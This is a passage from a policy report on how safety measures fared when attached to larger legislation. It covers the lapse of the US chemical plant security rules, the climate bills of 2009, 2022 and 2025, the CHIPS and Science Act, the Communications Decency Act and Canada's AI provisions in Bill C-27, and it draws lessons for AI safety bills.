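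### Plant security in a spending bill

The prevention programme covers accidents. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, members of Congress also worried that terrorists might attack a chemical plant or steal its chemicals. Committees in both chambers wrote detailed security bills, but the chambers could not agree on one in 2006. Congress instead put a short placeholder, section 550, in the annual spending bill for the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

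Section 550 gave DHS six months to write security rules for high-risk plants and set that authority to expire after three years. It barred the department from rejecting a plant's security plan for lacking a particular measure, such as a switch to a less dangerous chemical. DHS issued the rules in 2007 as the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS.

By 2023, DHS had classified about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. Each of these plants had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fencing, access and cybersecurity. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order a plant to fix any problems they found. DHS also checked workers and unescorted visitors against the federal terrorist watchlist, which companies cannot see.

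Congress renewed the programme repeatedly, at first through spending bills. In 2014 it passed a separate, much fuller law, but that was also temporary, and its last extension ran to 27 July 2023. The date was awkward because it fell two months before the end of the fiscal year, when Congress usually passes a stopgap spending bill that can include short extensions of other laws.

Representative Laurel Lee of Florida introduced a bill that July with a new expiry date of 30 September 2025, the last day of the fiscal year. The House committee changed the date back to late July. *CFATS and Congress* (2023), from the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, pointed out that Lee's date would have let Congress add later extensions to must-pass spending bills. The House passed the amended bill on 25 July by 409 votes to 1.

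The next day, Senator Gary Peters asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which skips the usual steps but fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul (2023) said of the programme in his floor speech, "I am actually for it", but argued that insurers would make companies protect their plants without government involvement. He also complained that the committee had held no hearings. According to the blog, Paul could have pressed for one as the committee's senior Republican.

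In the blog's view, the objection had another purpose. Paul wanted to add an amendment requiring Congress's auditors to check new bills for overlap with existing programmes, an idea he was already promoting in a separate bill. Here the unrelated goal came from the person blocking the safety measure, who would let it through only with his amendment attached.

The Senate passed the annual defence bill 86 to 11 the following day and left for its summer recess without acting on CFATS, which expired that night (MCAC, *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*, 2023). Adding an extension to the defence bill would not have prevented the lapse, because the two chambers did not agree on a final text until December. Congress could have used that bill, or a later one, to restore the programme, but it never did.

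DHS can no longer require plants to report their chemicals, follow security plans or accept inspections. It still offers free advice through the voluntary ChemLock scheme, but has stopped most on-site assessments. DHS had 214 people working on chemical security in September 2024, after its legal authority had lapsed, and 52 a year later. In its fiscal 2026 budget, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment FY 2026 CISA Budget* (2026), the administration cited the mandatory programme's expiry as a reason to cut inspectors and end ChemLock.

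Plant owners and officials told GAO that the loss of watchlist checks was the most serious gap. At the time of the lapse, DHS was checking about 500,000 people continuously, for about $500,000 a year. Over the life of the programme, it found 13 people on the watchlist. GAO recommended that DHS work out a voluntary version, but DHS declined, partly because it no longer had the legal framework behind the old checks. DHS has not assessed how much security plants have lost overall, and GAO found the old inspection data too unreliable to use.

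### Expiry dates and industry resistance

All three vehicles got their chemical provisions into law. What mattered more later was what would happen if Congress did nothing.

| Measure | Vehicle | If Congress does nothing | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-to-know rules | Superfund renewal, 1986 | Duties continue | In force |
| Accident-prevention rules | Clean Air Act Amendments, 1990 | Authority continues, but EPA can change the rules | In force, with cuts proposed |
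| Chemical Safety Board | Clean Air Act Amendments, 1990 | Money runs out | Open on stopgap funding |
| Plant security | DHS spending bill, 2006 | Authority ends | Lapsed in July 2023 |

Paul could end the plant-security programme with a single objection because its supporters needed a new law to keep it. Section 112(r) is permanent, so an opponent would have to pass a law to repeal it, which normally takes 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature. EPA has still weakened its accident rules without a vote in Congress, but a later administration can strengthen them again under the same authority, as Biden's did in 2024. DHS would need a new law to restore the plant-security rules.

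The type of bill that carried the rules explains only part of this difference. Clauses in an annual spending bill normally last one year unless the text provides otherwise, which encourages temporary drafting. But Superfund's taxes were temporary too, and Congress gave Title III no expiry date. Congress also kept the time limit on the plant security rules when it gave them their own law in 2014. That law had replaced section 550 before the lapse, so section 550's short text can't explain it. The expiry date explains the lapse better than the spending bill does. But the expiry date and the use of a spending bill may have had the same cause, since Congress could not agree on a permanent law in 2006 and chose a temporary rider instead.

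The timing of an expiry date also matters. Paul, who now chairs the Senate homeland security committee, is also holding up the long-term renewal of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks, insisting that it include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). That law first expired on 30 September 2025, at the end of the fiscal year, and lapsed for about six weeks until Congress revived it in the stopgap bill that ended that autumn's government shutdown. Adler and Wilkerson are right that expiry dates give sponsors a predictable opportunity, but these dates give the same opportunity to anyone who can block a renewal.

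The chemical record doesn't show that provisions with staffed offices outlast those that only impose duties. The plant security program lapsed even though it had far more staff than the Chemical Safety Board, which has not lapsed. Title III, which relies mainly on duties to plan and report, has lasted 40 years.

A rival explanation is that chemical companies would have weakened or ended these measures whatever bill they were in. Much of the record fits this explanation. Companies supported the 1999 restrictions on disclosing worst-case scenarios, and industry groups petitioned EPA to reconsider its 2017 rule. Section 550 in effect barred the government from requiring safer chemicals or processes, and companies had long opposed such requirements. Industry pressure therefore probably limited how strict the rules became, under both permanent and temporary laws.

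The programme lapsed even though the chemical industry wanted it to continue. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that companies joined lawmakers in warning of the danger, and described Paul as a lone holdout. In the American Chemistry Council's *National Chemical Security Program Vital to Combating Terrorism*, manufacturers explained that the background checks they could buy did not include the watchlist. Paul had argued that the programme burdened small companies. According to 3E, a chemical-compliance company, the head of the chemical distributors' association replied that 98% of its members were small businesses and that many of them supported renewal.

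Paul also called the programme redundant, citing GAO's *Chemical Security* (2021), which found eight federal programmes whose requirements or guidance generally matched at least half of the 18 standards. But the audit identified only about 550 of the 3,300 regulated plants, or one in six, as subject to other federal programmes, so redundancy was a weak reason to let the whole programme end.

Industry support may have depended on flexible rules. Companies got watchlist checks they could not buy elsewhere, and the government could not order them to replace a dangerous chemical. A stricter programme might have had fewer supporters in 2023, but it would not have needed a vote that year if its authority had been permanent.

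Even so, the temporary rider may have been worth accepting. Congress did not agree on a fuller text until 2014. If sponsors had refused section 550 and waited, high-risk plants might have gone eight more years without federal security rules. Instead, they had such rules from 2007 to 2023.

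## Climate measures in the US bills of 2009, 2022 and 2025

Unlike the chemical rules, climate measures let us compare a failure with a success, because one large package failed in the Senate in 2010 and another became law in 2022. But they are a looser match for AI provisions than the chemical rules were, because global warming does its damage over decades.

### The cap and the price of House votes

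Henry Waxman of California and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, both Democrats, built the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009 around a cap-and-trade system. The government would limit total greenhouse-gas emissions each year and issue permits, called allowances, each covering one tonne. Companies would need enough allowances to cover their emissions and could trade them, so most cuts would happen where they were cheapest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Greenhouse Gas Legislation* (2009), the limit would have fallen to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. By 2016 it would have covered about 85% of US emissions.

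Many Democrats on Waxman's committee represented districts that produced or burned coal, and free emission allowances were the most valuable thing he could offer them. President Obama had campaigned on auctioning all allowances. By the time the bill passed the House, its sponsors had agreed to give away 85% of them at the outset, according to *With Something for Everyone, Climate Bill Passed* (Broder, 2009). Jones Day's *House Passes Waxman-Markey Climate Change Bill* (2009) puts the free share at about 70%, but the Congressional Research Service's breakdown for 2016 shows 16.5% going to auction, which is closer to Broder's figure.

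Giving away allowances kept the 2009 bill's emissions cap the same, because the total number of allowances didn't change. It mainly changed who got the money. Jones Day estimated that auctioning all the allowances would have raised about $80 billion a year.

The farm concessions affected the cap more directly. Companies could meet part of their obligation with offsets, which are credits for emissions reductions made outside the capped industries, for example by a farmer planting trees. The bill allowed up to two billion tonnes of offsets a year, equal to more than a quarter of US emissions in 2005. If a farmer would have planted the trees anyway, the company that buys the credit emits an extra tonne without any additional reduction elsewhere. A lax regulator that approved many such credits could therefore have undone much of the cap.

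Collin Peterson, who chaired the House Agriculture Committee, wanted the Agriculture Department rather than EPA to oversee farm and forestry offsets. He claimed to have as many as 45 Democrats ready to vote no, according to EESI (2009), an energy-policy institute in Washington. Three days before the vote, Waxman agreed. The deal also exempted farms and forestry from the cap and, for five years, suspended EPA's estimates of the emissions that biofuel crops cause by changing land use abroad.

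Southeastern Democrats got the renewable electricity requirement weakened from 25% by 2025 to 15% by 2020. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that the weaker standard might produce less wind and solar power than no standard, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Compromise shaped climate bill*. Among the smaller deals Broder lists, Bobby Rush of Illinois withheld his support until he got nearly $1 billion for energy jobs, job training and related programmes, and a new member from Florida got a $50 million hurricane research centre.

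The bill grew from 648 pages in March to 927 when its sponsors introduced it in May (Johnson 2009, *Waxman and Markey Release Full Text of American Clean Energy and Security Act*), and had 1,428 when it passed. Some of the late additions fitted badly with the rest of the bill. The farm deal created a second offset programme almost identical to EPA's. It also excluded agriculture and forestry from the definition of "capped sector", a term that the Congressional Research Service could not find elsewhere in the bill.

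The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. It would have failed if four supporters had voted no, so the deal with Peterson was probably necessary. But John Barrow of Georgia voted against the bill even after winning a concession he had pressed for, the weaker renewable standard.

### Why the Senate never voted

The Senate needed 60 votes to end debate. Democrats and their allies held 59 seats by the spring of 2010, and several of those senators would not support a cap. When Joseph Lieberman, one of the bill's Senate sponsors, lobbied Evan Bayh of Indiana, Bayh held up a map of how much each state relied on coal, which supplied 94% of Indiana's electricity.

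Reconciliation, the budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, had seemed unavailable for cap-and-trade since April 2009. That month the Senate voted 67 to 31 to ban its use for that purpose, with 26 Democrats in favour, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 126*. Talking Points Memo's *Climate Change Amendment Stricken From Budget* reports that House and Senate negotiators later removed the ban, but that their report indicated they would not use the procedure anyway.

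Lieberman, John Kerry and the Republican Lindsey Graham therefore had to find Republican votes. Ryan Lizza's New Yorker article reconstructing their talks is preserved in a BP email, Proegler's *New Yorker & Green Wire* (2010). The senators first tried offering individual Republicans what they wanted. They asked Lisa Murkowski of Alaska to write the oil drilling section, and she proposed opening the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, which even Graham opposed. George LeMieux of Florida told them "My heart's with you" but would not join publicly, because the governor who had appointed him was in a difficult Republican primary.

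They then turned to industry, hoping companies would win over Republicans, and let the US Chamber of Commerce draft a clause that would have stopped EPA from regulating carbon under the Clean Air Act. The House bill had already limited that power in a different way, as the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* (2009) notes. If the package had passed, it would have added an emissions cap and replaced some existing authority.

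Meanwhile, the White House gave away much of what the senators had planned to trade for votes. Within about two months it proposed $54.5 billion in nuclear loan guarantees, delayed EPA's carbon rules and opened new waters to drilling, without getting any senator's vote in return. On 20 April 2010, a BP oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and made the drilling concession a liability. Graham left the talks that month, and in July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill without holding a vote.

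*Naming the Problem*, by the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), attributes the 2009 bill's failure to its supporters' strategy as well as the Senate's rules. It explains that a coalition of company heads and environmental groups ran the main campaign for the bill and negotiated a blueprint in private. The companies had more bargaining power because they could win concessions inside the coalition while their trade associations lobbied against the bill, whereas the environmental groups had to defend every compromise or lose the deal. The environmental groups also lacked a large local network like the one health reformers used that year to put pressure on members of Congress. Republicans were moving to the right, and their voters punished compromise on climate.

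She adds that the bill offered ordinary families little they could see. This was partly a matter of presentation, because the plan for 2016 set aside 15% of allowances to help low-income households and gave more to utilities to hold down energy bills. But in a May 2009 poll, only 24% of respondents said they understood what cap-and-trade meant.

Eric Pooley, who had written a history of the campaign and then joined one of the environmental groups in the coalition, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He argued that the coalition was the biggest reason the bill passed the House, and that nobody had expected the coalition alone to win the Senate. He thought the campaigners had a sound plan but carried it out badly, while Obama put health care first and oil companies stepped up their opposition. Skocpol answered in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that the bill had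 never been close to passing the Senate, and cited the Democrats who had voted to rule out reconciliation.

That vote is the strongest evidence in the dispute. It came before the Tea Party protests of summer 2009 and the worst of the health-care fight, so neither can have caused it. Some of the 26 Democrats may have been defending Senate procedure rather than opposing a cap, but their votes still blocked the easiest way to pass one. Pooley may well be right that the coalition won the House, but he doesn't explain where the missing Senate votes would have come from.

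### Climate spending in a budget bill

Democrats tried again in 2021 through reconciliation, with 50 senators and a vice president who could break ties. The Byrd rule, which keeps out provisions with no real budget effect, made an ordinary limit on emissions very hard to include, so they relied on financial incentives instead. An early version would have paid utilities to add clean power and charged those that fell behind. The sponsors dropped that plan after Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, opposed it.

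Manchin and the Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, agreed in July 2022 on a smaller package called the Inflation Reduction Act. Its sponsors estimated that the energy and climate measures would cost about $369 billion over ten years. Most of that was tax credits for wind and solar power, nuclear plants, electric cars, home improvements and factories. The act also let Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, negotiate some drug prices, and it set a 15% minimum tax on very large companies. These two measures had little to do with climate, but they raised or saved enough money for the whole bill to reduce the deficit, as Manchin had insisted.

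The Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act on 7 August 2022 by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie. Republicans used the Byrd rule against a $35 monthly cap on insulin costs for people with private insurance. Fifty-seven senators voted to keep the cap, three short of the 60 needed. An AI safety duty with the same support would fail in the same way.

The closest thing to a regulation in the climate part of the 2022 bill was a charge on oil and gas companies that leaked too much methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. The charge could stay in a budget bill because it raised revenue.

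Manchin also won a concession for oil and gas. The act barred the Interior Department for ten years from approving new wind or solar projects on federal land unless it had recently held an oil and gas lease sale. The department also had to have offered at least two million acres for oil and gas leasing over the previous year, or half the acreage that companies had asked for, whichever was less. A similar rule tied offshore wind leases to offshore drilling. Energy Innovation, a climate research firm, estimated in 2022 that the act would avoid at least 24 tonnes of emissions for every tonne that its oil and gas provisions added. If that estimate was roughly right, the concession did little to reduce the act's climate benefit.

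In 2009, sponsors made concessions to dozens of House members, and to industries that had no votes, but still had to start again in the Senate. A few of the House deals also addressed senators' concerns, such as involving the Agriculture Department in offsets, which Debbie Stabenow of Michigan wanted too. But a concession to a coal utility could not protect a Republican senator from a primary challenge. In 2022, the sponsors knew whose vote they lacked and bargained with him directly. Concessions seem to work only when they go to the people whose votes decide the outcome, and only if those people are politically able to accept them.

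Bundling probably helped the climate measures in 2022, since the drug and tax measures paid for the climate spending. It is harder to say whether a separate climate bill could have passed. Congress can normally pass only one reconciliation bill on spending and taxes under each budget resolution, so Democrats had a strong reason to put all their priorities in one bill.

### The 2025 cuts

Republicans won the presidency and both chambers in 2024, and in 2025 they used the same procedure to cut back the credits. They did this in the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax package from which the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate vote was again 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. President Trump signed the bill on 4 July 2025, less than three years after the Inflation Reduction Act became law.

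| Measure in the 2022 act | Change in the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| Credits for electric cars | Ended after 30 September 2025 |
| Credits for rooftop solar and home efficiency | Ended after 2025 |
| Credits for wind and solar power plants | Only for projects that start construction by 4 July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027 |
| Credit for clean hydrogen | Only for projects that start construction before 2028, five years earlier than before |
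| Methane charge | Postponed to 2034 |

The 2025 law mostly kept the credits for nuclear power, geothermal plants, batteries and carbon capture, but added limits on suppliers linked to China and some other countries. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the changes to energy credits would save roughly $500 billion over ten years, which helped pay for tax cuts elsewhere in the law.

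Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in July 2025 that the tax law would more than halve the clean generating capacity built by 2035. In September 2025 it projected that US emissions in 2035 would be 26% to 35% below 2005 levels, compared with 38% to 56% in its projection a year earlier. The later projection also reflects the administration's plans to repeal climate regulations, so the tax law accounts for only part of the change.

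Many supporters of the 2022 act had expected its credits to be hard to repeal because much of the new factory investment went to Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits, but nearly all of them then voted for the bill that cut them. They preferred losing the credits to defeating their party's main tax bill. Murkowski had more influence because the Senate vote was close. She helped win the extra year for wind and solar projects to start construction, then voted for the bill.

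Spending that one party passes with 51 votes can therefore be removed by another party with the same number, though attempts to do so can fail. In 2017, Republicans tried to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act through reconciliation and lost in the Senate, 49 to 51. Millions of people already had insurance through that law, while many of the clean-energy projects that the credits were meant to support did not yet exist.

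### Money and safety duties

Tax credits are an imperfect guide to how AI safety duties would fare. The Byrd rule would normally keep such duties out of a reconciliation bill and would also make it hard to repeal them in one, so passing or repealing a safety duty would usually take 60 Senate votes. Unlike repealing a tax credit, repealing a safety duty would not free up money for tax cuts.

The politics also differ, because companies that receive credits have a reason to defend them, though their efforts largely failed in 2025. A safety duty mostly costs the companies it covers. In this respect it is closer to the 2009 emissions cap than to the 2022 credits, since the cap would have bound companies whether or not they wanted to cooperate.

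Drafters could try to avoid the Byrd rule by turning a duty into a fee, as the 2022 act did for methane. A fee on AI developers without an audited safety framework might still fail if the Senate parliamentarian decided that the revenue was incidental to the policy. If the fee became law, Congress could remove it as easily as any other budget measure. In early 2025, Congress used a separate simple-majority procedure to cancel EPA's rule for collecting the methane charge, months before the budget law postponed the charge itself.

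## How a US research bill became the CHIPS and Science Act

The climate bills of 2009 and 2022 kept their main purpose to the end, despite their sponsors' concessions, but a science bill that Congress worked on from 2020 to 2022 did not. It began as a plan to spend far more on public research and became a law whose guaranteed money went mostly to the computer-chip industry. The bill had no catastrophic-risk provision, but its research goal was in a similar position, as the original purpose of a bill to which others later added their own goals.

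### How the Senate bill grew

Senators Chuck Schumer, a Democrat from New York, and Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the Endless Frontier Act in May 2020. It would have added a technology directorate to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, and given the directorate $100 billion over five years. NSF's whole budget that year was about $8 billion. The bill would also have renamed the agency the National Science and Technology Foundation (Ambrose, 2020, *Lawmakers Propose Dramatic Expansion of NSF to Boost US Technology*).

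The directorate lost most of that money before the bill reached the Senate floor. Unrelated goals had little to do with the cuts, since the senators who made them also wanted money for research. Ambrose (2021) reports in *Senate Taking Endless Frontier Act Dispute Into Floor Debate* that the leaders of the Commerce Committee first cut the $100 billion to about $45 billion. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico then got the committee to cut another $16 billion, which left the directorate with $29 billion, and to recommend $17 billion for the Energy Department instead. He and 19 other senators had argued that the department deserved a leading role, and 15 of them came from states with one of its laboratories. Young called the change a "poison pill" but voted for the bill.

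At the same meeting, the committee's chair, Maria Cantwell of Washington, attached a NASA bill that was further from the subject. It recommended $10 billion for two moon landers. NASA had just chosen to fund only one, which left out a team led by Blue Origin, a company based in Cantwell's state. Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the House Science Committee, complained in a statement that the Senate bill was "weighed down with hundreds of special interest provisions".

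Schumer, by then the majority leader, merged the bill with legislation from five other committees and renamed it the US Innovation and Competition Act. The largest addition was $52 billion for chip factories and chip research. Congress had created the chip programme in the annual defence bill a few months earlier but had not funded it.

Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. An authorisation sets up the programme and names a sum that lawmakers may spend on it, and an appropriation provides the money. Schumer's bill appropriated the chip money but only authorised the research sums. *Halftime for R&D Push as Senate Passes Endless Frontier Bill* (Ambrose, 2021) described these authorisations as non-binding targets.

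Other senators used the bill for their own causes. Brian Schatz of Hawaii led the effort to include a ban on selling shark fins, according to his office's *Schatz Provision To Protect Sharks From Brutal Finning Practice, Killings Passes Senate*. The Southern Shrimp Alliance, a trade group, credited Bill Cassidy of Louisiana with leading the push against imported seafood produced by forced labour.

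The Senate passed the bill, now 2,376 pages long, by 68 votes to 32 on 8 June 2021. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2021), Schumer credited the open process for the support from both parties. Senators had considered more than 20 amendments, mostly from Republicans.

### Two packages that did not match

Members of the House Science Committee had their own research bills and disliked the Senate's plan. A Democratic aide told Ambrose that senators had seen a gap in technology development, did not know how to fill it, and had decided to "use NSF as a vehicle".

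In February 2022 House Democrats put the committee's research measures into the America COMPETES Act, together with $52 billion for chips and many provisions that were not in the Senate bill. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the bill was nearly 3,000 pages long and included $8 billion to help developing countries deal with climate change. The American Bankers Association supported a clause in the bill that would let banks serve legal cannabis businesses, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House Advances SAFE Banking Act through China Competitiveness Bill* (2022). Senate leaders had already removed that clause from a defence bill, according to MJBizDaily's *US House passes measure that includes cannabis banking* (2022). The House bill also extended Pell Grants, the main federal grants for poorer students, to short job-training courses.

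The House Natural Resources Committee contributed a division on oceans. Jared Huffman of California promoted the division's measures on driftnets, marine mammals and coral reefs in his office's *Huffman Votes to Pass America COMPETES Act*. One opponent complained that the bill mentioned coral reefs more often than China, in a statement archived by Vote Smart as *House Democrats Pass Weak Anti-China Bill*.

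The House passed the COMPETES Act by 222 votes to 210. Only one Republican voted for it, which Ambrose (2022), in *House Passes COMPETES Act, Setting Up Negotiations With Senate*, took as a sign of trouble ahead. More than 100 lawmakers from the two chambers then tried to agree on a common text. They were still negotiating at the end of June, when Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, said there would be no deal while Democrats pursued their own budget bill, which later became the Inflation Reduction Act. Meanwhile, chip companies were warning that they might build their factories in other countries.

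In July Schumer gave up on the full package. He kept the chip money, added a tax credit for chip factories, and at first planned to pass little else. Research supporters in both parties pressed him for more, and the final text included authorisations for NSF and other science agencies. Leaders put the text into a leftover bill to fund Congress's own operations, and the law's official title still describes it as a spending bill for Congress. Oren Cass, a conservative policy writer, had welcomed the narrower approach in *Pass the CHIPS, Please* (2022), praising a bill that "focuses squarely on an especially pressing need".

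The Senate passed the CHIPS and Science Act on 27 July by 64 votes to 33, and the House followed the next day by 243 to 187.

In the Senate, the 2,376-page version had won four more votes than the short one, and 19 Republicans had supported it, compared with 17 for the short version in July. Those votes don't show that unrelated additions had been reducing support for the bill there. In the House, however, 24 Republicans voted for the short version, while only one had voted for COMPETES. As with the 2009 climate bill, a clause that won votes in one chamber could win none in the other, or even lose them.

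Leaders did not keep everything both chambers had passed. They dropped the shark-fin ban, which the law firm Akin Gump found in both bills. The chip money probably survived because it had support in both parties and because companies were about to decide where to build. The research authorisations also had support in both parties, and they cost nothing until a later Congress chose to fund them.

Some of the discarded additions later became law in other bills. That December's defence bill banned the sale of shark fins, and the One Big Beautiful Bill of 2025 opened Pell Grants to short courses, so the sponsors of these additions seem to have lost little by trying the research bill first.

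### Money for chips, targets for research

The act immediately appropriated $52.7 billion for chips. It authorised about $81 billion for NSF over five years, but directly provided only $200 million, in yearly sums, to train workers for the chip industry.

Later Congresses appropriated far less than the authorised amounts. The figures in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), except for the 2026 appropriation, which comes from Cummings's *NSF Lands $8.75B as Congress Rejects Trump's Proposed 57% Slash* (2026).

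| Fiscal year | Authorised for NSF | Appropriated | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | $11.9 billion | $9.9 billion | 83% |
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion | 58% |
| 2025 | $16.7 billion | $9.1 billion | 54% |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.75 billion | 49% |
| 2027 | $18.9 billion | Not settled | – |

Over the first four years, NSF received about $25 billion less than the act had authorised. Its 2026 budget was slightly smaller than the $8.8 billion it had in 2022, before the act passed, even without adjusting for inflation. For 2027, the White House requested only $3.4 billion for the agency's research account (*National Science Foundation*, 2026). House appropriators proposed $7 billion for the whole agency, according to the newsletter *Appropriations Update*, while Senate appropriators favoured a modest increase.

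The technology directorate, the centre of the original bill, did worse than the agency as a whole. The act authorised $16.3 billion for it over five years, about a sixth of the $100 billion that Schumer and Young had first proposed in 2020. In 2024 it received $618 million, less than a fifth of the $3.35 billion authorised for that year.

The shortfall in research funding had causes besides the chip subsidies. Congress passed laws in 2002, 2007 and 2010 that authorised large increases for NSF, and appropriations fell short after each one, according to the Congressional Research Service. In May 2021, Jerry Moran of Kansas, the senior Republican on the Senate panel that funds NSF, warned that it would be hard to get close to the bill's targets. If the Endless Frontier Act had passed alone, its research money would still have depended on yearly spending bills. The chip subsidies may even have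 helped the research sponsors, who might not have got a law passed without them.

Unlike the research sponsors, the chip sponsors got money that no later Congress had to approve. By the time President Biden left office in January 2025, the Commerce Department had signed agreements for about $34 billion of it. President Trump called the act "horrible", but undoing signed contracts is harder than leaving an authorisation unfunded. An AI safety office that a bill authorises but doesn't fund would, like NSF, depend on later Congresses for money, and it would probably have fewer universities and states to lobby for it.

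### The conditions on chip grants

An agency can also add goals after a law passes, when it decides how to carry the law out. In February 2023 the Commerce Department published its terms for awarding $39 billion for chip factories. Companies asking for more than $150 million had to provide child care for their own workers and the factory's construction workers, according to The Century Foundation's *CHIPS Act Child Care Requirements Already Showing Promise*. The department also wanted plans for bringing women into construction, using small and minority-owned suppliers, protecting the environment and investing in local housing or transport. It encouraged project labour agreements, which settle terms with unions before building starts.

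The best-known criticism came from the journalist Ezra Klein, whose *The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism* (2023) named the habit of attaching too many goals to one project. The article began with a block of flats for homeless people in San Francisco. A private donation let its builders avoid the rules that come with public money, and they finished in three years for less than $400,000 a flat. Comparable public projects often took six years or more and cost $600,000 to $700,000 a flat. Klein expected similar problems with chip factories, which the industry estimated cost about 30% more to build and run in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. He worried about the combined effect of the requirements, because "the additions are rarely matched by deletions", though he did not think a child-care rule would ruin a factory by itself.

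Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told Klein that the conditions served the main goal. She said builders were so scarce that companies would have to recruit women and therefore think about child care.

Two years later, Washington Monthly's *In Defense of Everything Bagel Liberalism* (2025) used the results to argue that Klein had been wrong about chips. About 600 companies had expressed interest in the money. After a delay caused partly by a shortage of skilled workers, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had opened a plant in Phoenix, which was producing a higher share of usable chips than its plants in Taiwan. Micron, an American chip maker, was building a day-care centre opposite its headquarters in Idaho. Environmental questions also affected where companies built, since a chip factory can use as much water as 30,000 households. Micron chose a site in New York State over one in Texas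 partly for its water supply, although TSMC chose Arizona, where water is scarce.

Three officials who had run the programme gave a more detailed account in Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?* Mike Schmidt, the programme's director, recalled spending hundreds of hours negotiating with companies, perhaps 30 minutes of it on child care. Money and legal risk took far longer to settle. His office judged each application as a whole instead of adding up points, so it could be lenient about a minor condition when national security was at stake.

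The conditions that did cause trouble were ones the office could not relax. The Davis-Bacon Act of 1931, which the Labor Department oversees, requires builders on federally funded projects to pay local prevailing wages. If a company took a grant for a half-built factory, someone had to check what every contractor had already paid its workers, which could mean tracing 20,000 people who had since left the site. Environmental reviews could have led to lawsuits, but Congress exempted most of the projects from them.

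These officials were defending their own work, and high demand for grants proves only that the subsidies were worth more to companies than the conditions cost them. Nobody has shown how many more factories the same money would have bought without the conditions. Still, the officials' account narrows Klein's criticism. An added goal does less damage when the agency in charge can weigh it against the main one than when a different agency or a court has the final word.

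### The Communications Decency Act

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 also carried an addition that had little to do with its purpose, which was to rewrite the rules on competition among telephone, cable and broadcasting companies. Senator James Exon of Nebraska wanted to keep pornography away from children online, and in June 1995 the Senate voted 84 to 16 to add his Communications Decency Act. His measure made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors over the internet, or to display "patently offensive" material where they could see it.

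Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden thought this was the wrong approach. They wrote an alternative that shielded websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted and protected sites that removed offensive material. The House adopted it by 420 votes to 4. Negotiators kept both measures, even though Cox and Wyden had meant theirs to replace Exon's. The dispute over decency did not slow the combined act, which passed the House 414 to 16 and the Senate 91 to 5.

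The Supreme Court struck down Exon's main provisions in June 1997, in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, because they would have suppressed a great deal of lawful speech between adults. The Cox–Wyden measure, now known as section 230, survived and became one of the legal foundations of social media.

The way Exon added the rules counted against them in court. Justice John Paul Stevens noted that lawmakers had put them in after the committee hearings ended or during floor debate, and he cited the lack of hearings and detailed findings when he explained why the Court thought the law too broad. An AI safety duty added late to a bill could face the same objection, at least if it restricts what companies may publish.

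## AI safety tied to privacy in Canada and to copyright in Britain

In Canada and Britain, the cabinet drafts most of the bills that pass and controls most of the parliamentary timetable, so a government can combine two goals in one bill before any member votes. Canada's government combined AI and privacy in a 2022 bill, and the British government planned in 2025 to combine AI and copyright, but neither effort produced a law.

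### What Canada's Bill C-27 would have required

Canada's Liberal government introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022, combining what Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform* calls "three distinct legislative initiatives". The first two were a new privacy law for businesses and a tribunal to review the privacy commissioner's decisions. The third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), would have regulated AI systems used in commerce.

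Most of AIDA's duties concerned "high-impact" systems. A company responsible for one would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm or biased results, publish a plain description of the system, and tell the minister if the system was likely to cause material harm. If a system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could have ordered the company to stop using it. The US House draft of 2026 gives no agency a similar power.

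AIDA was only partly a catastrophic-risk measure. It defined harm as injury or loss to an individual and set no threshold for mass casualties. According to the AI Safety Gov Tracker, the government's examples of high-impact systems included hiring tools, biometric identification and autonomous vehicles. The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to regulations, which the government did not expect to be in force before 2025.

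ChatGPT was released five months after the bill was introduced. In November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee studying the bill a long set of amendments. They listed seven classes of high-impact system and added separate duties for general-purpose systems, those designed for use in many fields. Developers of these systems would have had to assess possible harms, test their safeguards, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents. The duties would have covered the most capable models without singling them out. The proposed risk measure therefore grew stronger while it was attached to the privacy bill, but the committee never voted on the new duties.

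### Calls to split the bill

The law firm McInnes Cooper (2025) writes that AIDA's inclusion in a privacy bill was "a big surprise to many" and that the government had held no significant consultation with industry or civil society beforehand. Critics also objected that the industry minister would both promote and regulate AI.

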